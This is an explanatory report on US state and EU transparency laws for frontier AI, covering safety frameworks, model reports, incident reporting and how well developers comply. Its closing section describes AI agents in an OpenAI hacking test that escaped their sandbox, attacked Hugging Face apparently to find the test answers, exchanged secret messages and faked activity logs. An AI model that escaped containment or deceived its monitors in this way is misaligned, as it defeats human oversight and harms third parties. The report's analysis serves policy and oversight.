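# Transparency-Based AI Policy: Safety Frameworks, Incident Reporting, Whistleblower Protections and Third-Party Evaluation

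## What is transparency-based AI policy, and where did it come from?

Transparency-based AI policy requires developers of the most capable AI systems to disclose how they test those systems, what dangers they find and what they do about them. A typical law requires a developer to publish a safety plan, issue a report with each new model, notify a state agency of serious incidents and let its employees warn the authorities. Some versions also require an outside auditor. California enacted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes stricter requirements under its AI Act.

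The case for these laws begins with the fact that AI developers know more about their models than governments do. A developer can study a model for as long as it likes before anyone outside the company sees it, and can use it internally without ever releasing it. Governments learn mostly what the company chooses to tell them. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in a document published alongside its o3 and o4-mini models that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Any public health department would want to know this, but no law had required OpenAI to publish it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presents this passage alongside similar ones from Anthropic and Google, so much of its evidence of growing danger came from the companies themselves. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025),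 the California Legislature credited the major developers with voluntarily publishing safety plans, but judged that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

### Disclosure compared with other kinds of rule

Under a disclosure rule, the developer still decides whether to build and release a model. Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts. In the United States, for example, a drug maker cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A prescriptive technical standard requires a particular feature in a product, as when governments made car makers fit seat belts. Liability applies after harm occurs, as when sick smokers sued tobacco companies.

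Each of these approaches requires something that was hard to supply for AI in 2025. A licensing office has to know what a safe model looks like. A technical standard requires a fix that engineers agree on, and Bommasani and colleagues describe even the methods for evaluating models as nascent and ad hoc. Liability requires a victim who can prove the cause and, after a catastrophe, a defendant rich enough to pay. A disclosure rule can take effect without any of these, but it allows a developer to release a model without first satisfying an official that it is safe.

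In practice, transparency rules overlap with voluntary commitments, licensing and liability. SB 53 legally requires the largest developers to follow their own published plans, though they still choose what to promise. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, and the agency that receives it does not judge the model. Legislators can also offer protection from liability in exchange for disclosure. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill despite the similar name, Senator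 Bill Cunningham proposed to exempt developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

### Four families of measures

The measures fall into four groups. Published safety frameworks and model reports let anyone read and compare developers' promises and test results. Reports to government cover information too urgent or too sensitive for a website, such as incidents and summaries of the risks from a company's in-house use of its models. Whistleblower protections give insiders a channel that the company does not control. Outside evaluators and auditors check a developer's claims by testing the model or by examining whether the developer kept its promises.

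None of these measures is much use alone. Suppose a developer's framework promises that before every release it will test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. Under deadline pressure, managers skip the test, but the model report implies that they ran it. The company has violated SB 53 twice, by departing from its own framework and by publishing a misleading statement about it. Readers of the report can't tell, but an engineer responsible for risk assessment knows the test was skipped. SB 53 protects her if she goes to the state's Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the Act. Even if she kept quiet, an auditor with access to the company's internal records might notice the missing test. Both the engineer and the auditor rely on the published framework, because without it the company would not have promised to run the test.

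Illinois's law is the only American one that contains every link in that chain. California does not require an audit, and New York's Act has neither an audit requirement nor a whistleblower section. None of the three states requires developers to let outsiders test a model, and large developers only have to describe how they use third parties.

### Which models, and which risks

The American laws apply to frontier models, which they define by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations, including any later training that modifies the model. The model must also be a foundation model, which means it has broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses. Compute is a rough proxy for capability and becomes less reliable as training methods change, but a company can estimate it before training begins and so know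 whether the law will apply. A company that has trained a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the duties apply only to these developers.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York and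 Illinois copied this definition almost word for word.

The definition excludes many harms, including those from biased hiring software and damage that builds up over many small incidents. On a plain reading, it also excludes a cyberattack in which human criminals direct the model step by step, because it covers cyberattacks only when they happen without meaningful human supervision. The EU's list of risks is wider. It includes cyber offence in general and harmful manipulation, according to a comparison of the four regimes by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

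### From voluntary promises to statutes

Developers began disclosing safety information before laws required it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and report publicly on what the models could and could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers made further promises about safety testing and protocols. No authority could enforce either set of promises. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require developers to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

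California had meanwhile tried a stronger approach with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it singled out models by size and cost without considering where people used them. He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group on what the state should do instead.

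The group responded with *The California Report* in June 2025. It borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Officials who act early on thin evidence may impose useless rules, but if they wait for better evidence they may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues reply that a government can act in order to get the evidence. Disclosure duties, access for outside researchers and reports of adverse events all produce facts that legislators can use to write better-aimed rules later. The group calls this approach "trust but verify", meaning that governments rely on the companies' expertise, since the companies have most of it, and arrange for somebody independent to check their claims. The report adds that evidence doesn't have to come from harm that has already happened. Its example is a nuclear weapon, whose effects can be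 predicted without watching one explode.

The report supports the "verify" half with historical examples, particularly tobacco and oil companies that misrepresented what they knew about their products while governments were deciding what to do. It avoids attributing the same motives to AI companies. These cases show that firms sometimes hide bad news, but they are weaker evidence that a duty to publish would have changed the outcome. In the report's own success stories (seat belts, building codes and pesticide regulation), governments went on to impose requirements or licensing. The report endorses no particular bill, so it leaves open how far beyond disclosure the state should eventually go.

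Senator Scott Wiener took it up within weeks. He announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that SB 53, until then a smaller bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, would also require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents. He presented this as writing the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so that all of them would compete on the same terms. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's general duty of reasonable care. Legislators wrote in the findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no operative section makes this a duty.

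New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it in December and negotiated an amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. Developers must describe their safety practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider further reporting requirements.

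Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, after California and New York, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported his complaint that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) traces most of the Act to the California and New York laws and identifies the annual independent audit as the new element. Another law firm's note, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), treats the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers operate in all three states. That seems right for published documents, which people in any state can read online, but it holds only as long as Congress does not override the state laws.

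Supporters of SB 53 do not claim that it is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, presents the law as a first step that will mainly produce evidence for later policy. Singer was also a lead writer of *The California Report*, so *Trust but Verify* shows how the approach's own designers understand it.

The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act, a general statute on artificial intelligence. The Act places obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out how they can meet them. According to METR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, while Meta declined and must demonstrate compliance another way. The Code requires much more than disclosure, since signatories must also reduce the risks they find and justify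 to the European AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. But it gives the public less information, because frameworks and model reports go to the AI Office and signatories must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate the risk.

### The four regimes side by side

| Regime | Who is covered | Which risks | Main duties | In effect | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
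| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, summaries of internal-use risk, whistleblower protections | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General, from the same date |
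| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement, and no whistleblower section | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services, from the same date |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours, a disclosure statement and an annual independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General and state emergency management agency, as each duty begins |
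| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations on the EU market, with exceptions above and below the line | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports; under the Code also a framework and model reports | 2 August 2025 | European AI Office, from 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 doesn't say when developers' duties begin, so they take effect on California's default date for new statutes, which is the date METR lists. METR also describes New York's obligations as the same as California's except in detail and speed. This overstates the similarity, because New York's law has no whistleblower section.

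The Illinois General Assembly delayed the safety framework and audit requirements until 2028. Model reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and whistleblower protections have no separate start date, so they begin with the Act as a whole on 1 January 2027. Accounts of these dates disagree. The National Law Review (2026) places "many" of the substantive duties in 2028, while Davis Wright Tremaine names only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. Under the statute, a large developer's model report must summarise the risk assessments made under its framework a year before Illinois requires it to have one. This gap should matter little in practice, because California has required a framework from any company large enough to fall under the rule since January 2026.

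## What must developers publish about their safety plans and their models?

California's SB 53 requires two kinds of public document. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, which is a standing plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks across all their frontier models. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York and Illinois copied both requirements with small changes.

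### What goes into a safety framework

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach each of ten subjects, but it does not prescribe the approach.

Most of the plan depends on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a developer will treat a model as potentially catastrophic. The developer must explain how it defines them and how it tests whether a model has reached one. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at the point where AI made AI research substantially faster, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration (quoted from *Silent Revision*, Zhu's 2026 study of how developers rewrite these documents). A number like that lets outsiders argue about whether the company has reached it.

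The developer must then describe its mitigations, such as filters that block questions about making pathogens. It must also explain how it reviews its test results and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a strict version, in which a model that reaches a stated level of risk must have safeguards of a stated strength, and the company pauses if it can't provide them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tie safeguards to risk levels in this way or to pause, so on a plain reading, a developer could comply by writing that its executives will look at the results and decide what to do.

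The framework must also cover the security of model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The developer must describe how it stops both outsiders and its own staff from altering or moving unreleased weights without permission. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum level of security, which California does not. According to METR, signatories must at least defend against outside attackers who don't work for a state and against insiders, including a model that copies itself out of the company.

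The last item on California's list is risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers often use a model internally before external testing is finished. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, cites OpenAI's statement that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

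The other five subjects are how the developer uses national and international standards, uses third-party assessors, updates the framework, responds to critical safety incidents, and makes sure through internal governance that staff follow the plan.

Little of this was new to the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine developers' published policies and protection of model weights in eleven. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the state measures that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while the more demanding bills failed.

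### How a company's own promises become law

SB 53 makes safety frameworks legally binding by requiring large developers to "comply with" their own. A developer that violates its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law separately bans misleading statements about compliance, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

How strictly a safety plan binds a developer depends on its wording. Suppose one developer promises to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before release, and another promises to do so "as appropriate". If both release a model without testing it, the first breaks the law, but the second probably doesn't, because it can argue that testing wasn't appropriate. Stelling and colleagues add that nobody yet knows what will count as a violation.

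This design spares legislators from writing the tests. If a developer discovers a new kind of danger, or a better way to measure an old one, it can revise its framework without new legislation, and it must then follow the revised version. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

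A developer can also use the same procedure to weaken its framework. It is then bound only by the weaker text, and SB 53 does not require an official to find the justification for the change persuasive. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count how much detail California should expect in a framework among the choices the state still has to make.

### The report on each model

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less need only publish a transparency report that gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers the model's dangers, so a well-funded startup could train a model above the compute threshold and release it in California without publishing any safety test results. The legislature seems to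 have known this, since it wrote in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

Large developers must also summarize four things: the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. They can put all of this in the system card they would have published anyway. Since the law requires only summaries, a developer need not describe its tests in enough detail for anyone to repeat them. If no third party tested the model, the developer can comply by reporting that.

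The duty begins with deployment, which SB 53 defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification or combination with other software. A company that uses a model only internally publishes no report on it, however capable the model is. The state receives only a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies could publish redacted versions of those summaries with little extra effort. The paper concedes that a developer could understate the danger of an internal model and outsiders would struggle to notice. But it argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later use their written reports against them. This argument offers little reassurance, because the reports can only hurt a company if somebody eventually learns what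 was happening inside it.

European regulators get a good deal more. Before a developer that has signed the Code of Practice puts one of the most capable models on the EU market, it must send the AI Office a report that covers:

- the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation
- how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks
- what part independent evaluators played
- which safety and security measures protect the model
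- why the remaining risk is acceptable

A Californian developer can report that a model reached a dangerous threshold and list its safeguards without arguing that they are good enough. A signatory of the Code has to make that argument, and an official with technical staff can disagree. The European document is fuller, but the public sees at most a summary of it, so researchers and journalists may learn more about a model from its Californian report.

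### What developers may redact

SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These exceptions are hard to object to in principle. A full account of how a model helped testers with a biological weapon would help somebody build one, and a detailed description of how a company protects its model weights would help somebody steal them.

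Trade secrets are the exception most open to abuse, since a company can plausibly describe much of its testing as commercially valuable. To limit abuse, the legislature required developers to describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and to keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore know that something is missing, and a later investigator should be able to find the original. But the developer still makes the first decision about what to remove, and it can also withhold information by never writing it down.

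### How good are the documents?

The most detailed grading of safety frameworks appeared in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

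The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best practice among the twelve on each criterion. They call this score the peer ceiling.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

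The low absolute scores are not very surprising, because nuclear engineers have had decades to develop their methods and AI developers only a few years. The gap between the median and the peer ceiling is harder to excuse. It is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practices from other industries without waiting for new science. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero.

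Some of the weaknesses make it harder for a framework to bind a company. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. They scored only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests.

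The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their flagship models, from the training data to the effects on the economy. The latest edition is Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported as current in October 2026. It gave thirteen companies an average of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, which the researchers read as a sign that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

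The average had been 58 a year earlier, and headlines about a collapse in transparency come from that comparison. It deserves some caution because the team rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, that it had never scored before. The team also relied on reports that companies prepared for the purpose in 2024, but in 2025 it had to gather the information itself for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic. Among companies scored in both years, Anthropic fell by 5 points and Google by 6, which the new indicators could easily explain. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* highlights Meta's fall from 60 to 31, which is too large to explain so easily.

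SB 53 will not raise these scores much. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, usage and economic impact, none of which SB 53 requires transparency reports to cover. They disclosed more about their safety and capability tests, but often left out the methods, and none adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Transparency reports under SB 53 can omit this information too. Without knowing the overlap, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or remembered the answer.

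No one appears to have graded the 2026 documents against SB 53's list of subjects. The closest substitute is the safety-framework grade in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Its reviewers had the relevant provisions of SB 53 as background but did not grade companies on compliance. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) provides grades from shortly before the law took effect.

| Developer | Framework grade, December 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 |
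|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Two companies' ratings went up, two went down and one stayed the same. The reviewers noted that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but still found few quantitative thresholds and little independent oversight. The ratings average the opinions of a small panel whose membership changed slightly between editions, so a shift of one step means little. Still, if SB 53 had sharply improved the frameworks in its first five months, the ratings would probably reflect that.

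### Can a developer comply by promising little?

The obvious objection is that developers write the rules they have to follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) accepts that the law holds companies to their own commitments but says it provides no systematic way to check that they keep them. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly finds that companies disclose what they intend to do but nobody verifies that they did it. Illinois's audits should partly address this from 2028, though auditors can't do much about commitments that require little of a company in the first place.

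There has already been thin compliance with a related California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reviewed the first disclosures and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all posted something, but Google had posted only one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. SB 53 is harder to satisfy this way, because developers must address ten subjects and a misleading answer is itself a violation. But a short, honest and vague answer on each subject would probably comply. New York requires developers to describe safety practices "in detail", which gives an enforcer there a better argument against vague answers.

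A company can also retreat from strong promises. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to contain a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

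According to Zhu, Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments. The argument for the new condition is presumably that if a careful company stops while its rivals continue, someone less careful will build the dangerous models anyway. Anthropic has since endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that it would pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

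A lone pause might well achieve little. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when keeping it was hard. Other companies have reasoned the same way. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause, and they worried that if each developer's caution depends on its rivals' caution, all of them will become less cautious.

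SB 53 was in force throughout but did not prevent Anthropic's change. It is unclear whether the old pledge was ever legally binding. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, whose wording on updates follows SB 53 almost word for word, and a court might treat that as the framework the company must obey. If so, a developer can put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy that SB 53 does not require it to follow. The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

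Defenders of disclosure can reply that the public knows about Anthropic's retreat because the policy was public. Journalists covered it within days. The institute's panel called for Anthropic to reverse it, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the criticism to a wider audience. Legislators who had assumed that companies would restrain themselves now have a documented reason to doubt it, which a secret policy would not have given them. So far, though, Anthropic has faced few consequences. The same panel gave Anthropic's framework a higher grade than before, because the rest of the document was more detailed than any other company's.

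The reply also depends on readers noticing what changed, which is easy for a famous pledge and much harder for the rest of a long policy. Zhu traced individual commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. He found that for 64% of material changes, someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of those cases, the company mentioned the general area without giving the specifics; in the rest, it did not mention the area at all. Across all the revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were more likely to leave out a weakening than a strengthening.

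Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 material changes, and by this test the company's account did not identify 58 of them. One of these removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind deleted the doubling from its research threshold, leaving only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Its announcement said the revision "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

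Zhu worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding. When he tested other Claude models on a sample, their labels for whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change often differed from his, so the 64% figure is less reliable than it looks. Their labels for which commitments had become weaker matched his much more closely.

His data also allow a rough test of the worry that SB 53 will lead companies to promise less once their promises can cost them money. In revisions completed before the law took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in later revisions. Eight revisions are too few to settle the matter, but they show no sign that the law led companies to weaken their commitments more. Companies didn't become more forthcoming either, as they failed to identify 60% of changes before the law took effect and 67%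 after.

SB 53 requires developers to justify changes to their safety frameworks, but they can do so without listing what they changed. The EU Code requires a changelog of how and why the framework changed, but a general description can satisfy that too. Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most revisions to its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not of version 3.0, the largest revision. It also keeps an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them.

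## What must be reported to the government, and how quickly?

Some facts about a model are too urgent to wait for its next public report or too sensitive to publish. SB 53 requires developers to send these privately to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident soon after discovering it. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. New York, Illinois and the EU also have incident reporting rules, mostly with shorter deadlines.

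### What counts as a critical safety incident

Under the definition that the California Legislature adopted, any one of four events qualifies:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, if it results in death or bodily injury
- actual harm of the kind that the Act's definition of catastrophic risk describes
- a developer's loss of control over a frontier model, if someone is killed or injured as a result
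- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased and did not happen in a test "designed to elicit this behavior"

Under SB 53, developers must report theft of model weights or loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The threshold for catastrophic harm is much higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and the developer found out the same day, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt as a result.

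Deception is the only category that can apply before any harm occurs. Its exception for evaluations covers only tests designed to bring out deception. A model that deceives the people monitoring it in such a test has not caused a reportable incident, but the exception does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a mathematics test.

Earlier versions of the bill covered more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the text as amended on 5 September 2025, lists the changes made since the committee first approved the bill. Legislators had narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, and replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models with confidential summaries. According to the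 committee, these changes answered opponents' concerns. Several business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it.

The whistleblower part of SB 53 still has a slightly wider definition that also covers theft of model weights leading to property damage. That definition helps determine which employees have special protection but does not change what a company must report.

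New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically to California, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The EU's AI Act uses a different term, "serious incident". As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, this covers an incident or malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

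- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The Code of Practice is more specific about serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights, and sets a deadline for reporting them. A signatory could therefore have to report a theft to the EU that it could legally withhold from California.

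### The deadlines

The table draws on SB 53 and, for the other regimes, on METR's comparison.

| Regime | Event | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
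| All three states | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | European AI Office |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | European AI Office |
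| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | European AI Office |

California's SB 53 requires a warning within 24 hours only when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent danger, so the event must already meet the definition of such an incident. If a developer learns that thieves are about to use its stolen model to attack a hospital, but nobody has yet been harmed, the law on a plain reading does not require a warning within 24 hours. This gap matters for companies that would not call the police voluntarily.

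### What the reports contain, and who can read them

An incident report in California can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the event was associated with internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The EU Code requires signatories to investigate serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what their reports must include, such as a timeline, the harm and who it affected, the chain of events, the model's part in them, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must also check media reports, research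 papers and incident databases for incidents, and give users and other companies a way to report problems. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES, but OES only has to review developers' reports.

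The public will get a summary at most. From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models, so OES may struggle to describe even one serious incident without revealing which company was involved.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells OES in writing. They are required even if no incident has occurred.

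SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessments the company has made, but it sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly the company must assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty gives companies a reason to assess their models less rigorously, or not at all. The company must follow its own safety framework, but this limits the problem only if the framework is specific about internal use.

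OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The section that lets OES forward incident reports to the Governor or the federal government does not mention the summaries, and neither does the requirement for a yearly report. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information about national security, and states often lack the expertise to act on it. Keeping the summaries secret is easier to defend, since the details could help somebody steal the model.

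### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 shows how these rules apply in practice. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The test used agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on computers with little or no human direction. The agents got out of the isolated environment OpenAI had built for the test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were apparently looking for the test's answers.

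OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

In **California**, the categories for theft of weights and loss of control don't apply, because nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack. The catastrophic-harm category fits the type of event well, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Deception is the only remaining category.

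In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, but noted that public reporting did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks like a clear case of deception aimed at a developer's monitoring.

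The exception for evaluations probably does not cover this incident. OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking within a closed environment, and there is no sign that it also designed the test to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exception too broadly by treating the incident as excluded because it began in a safety evaluation.

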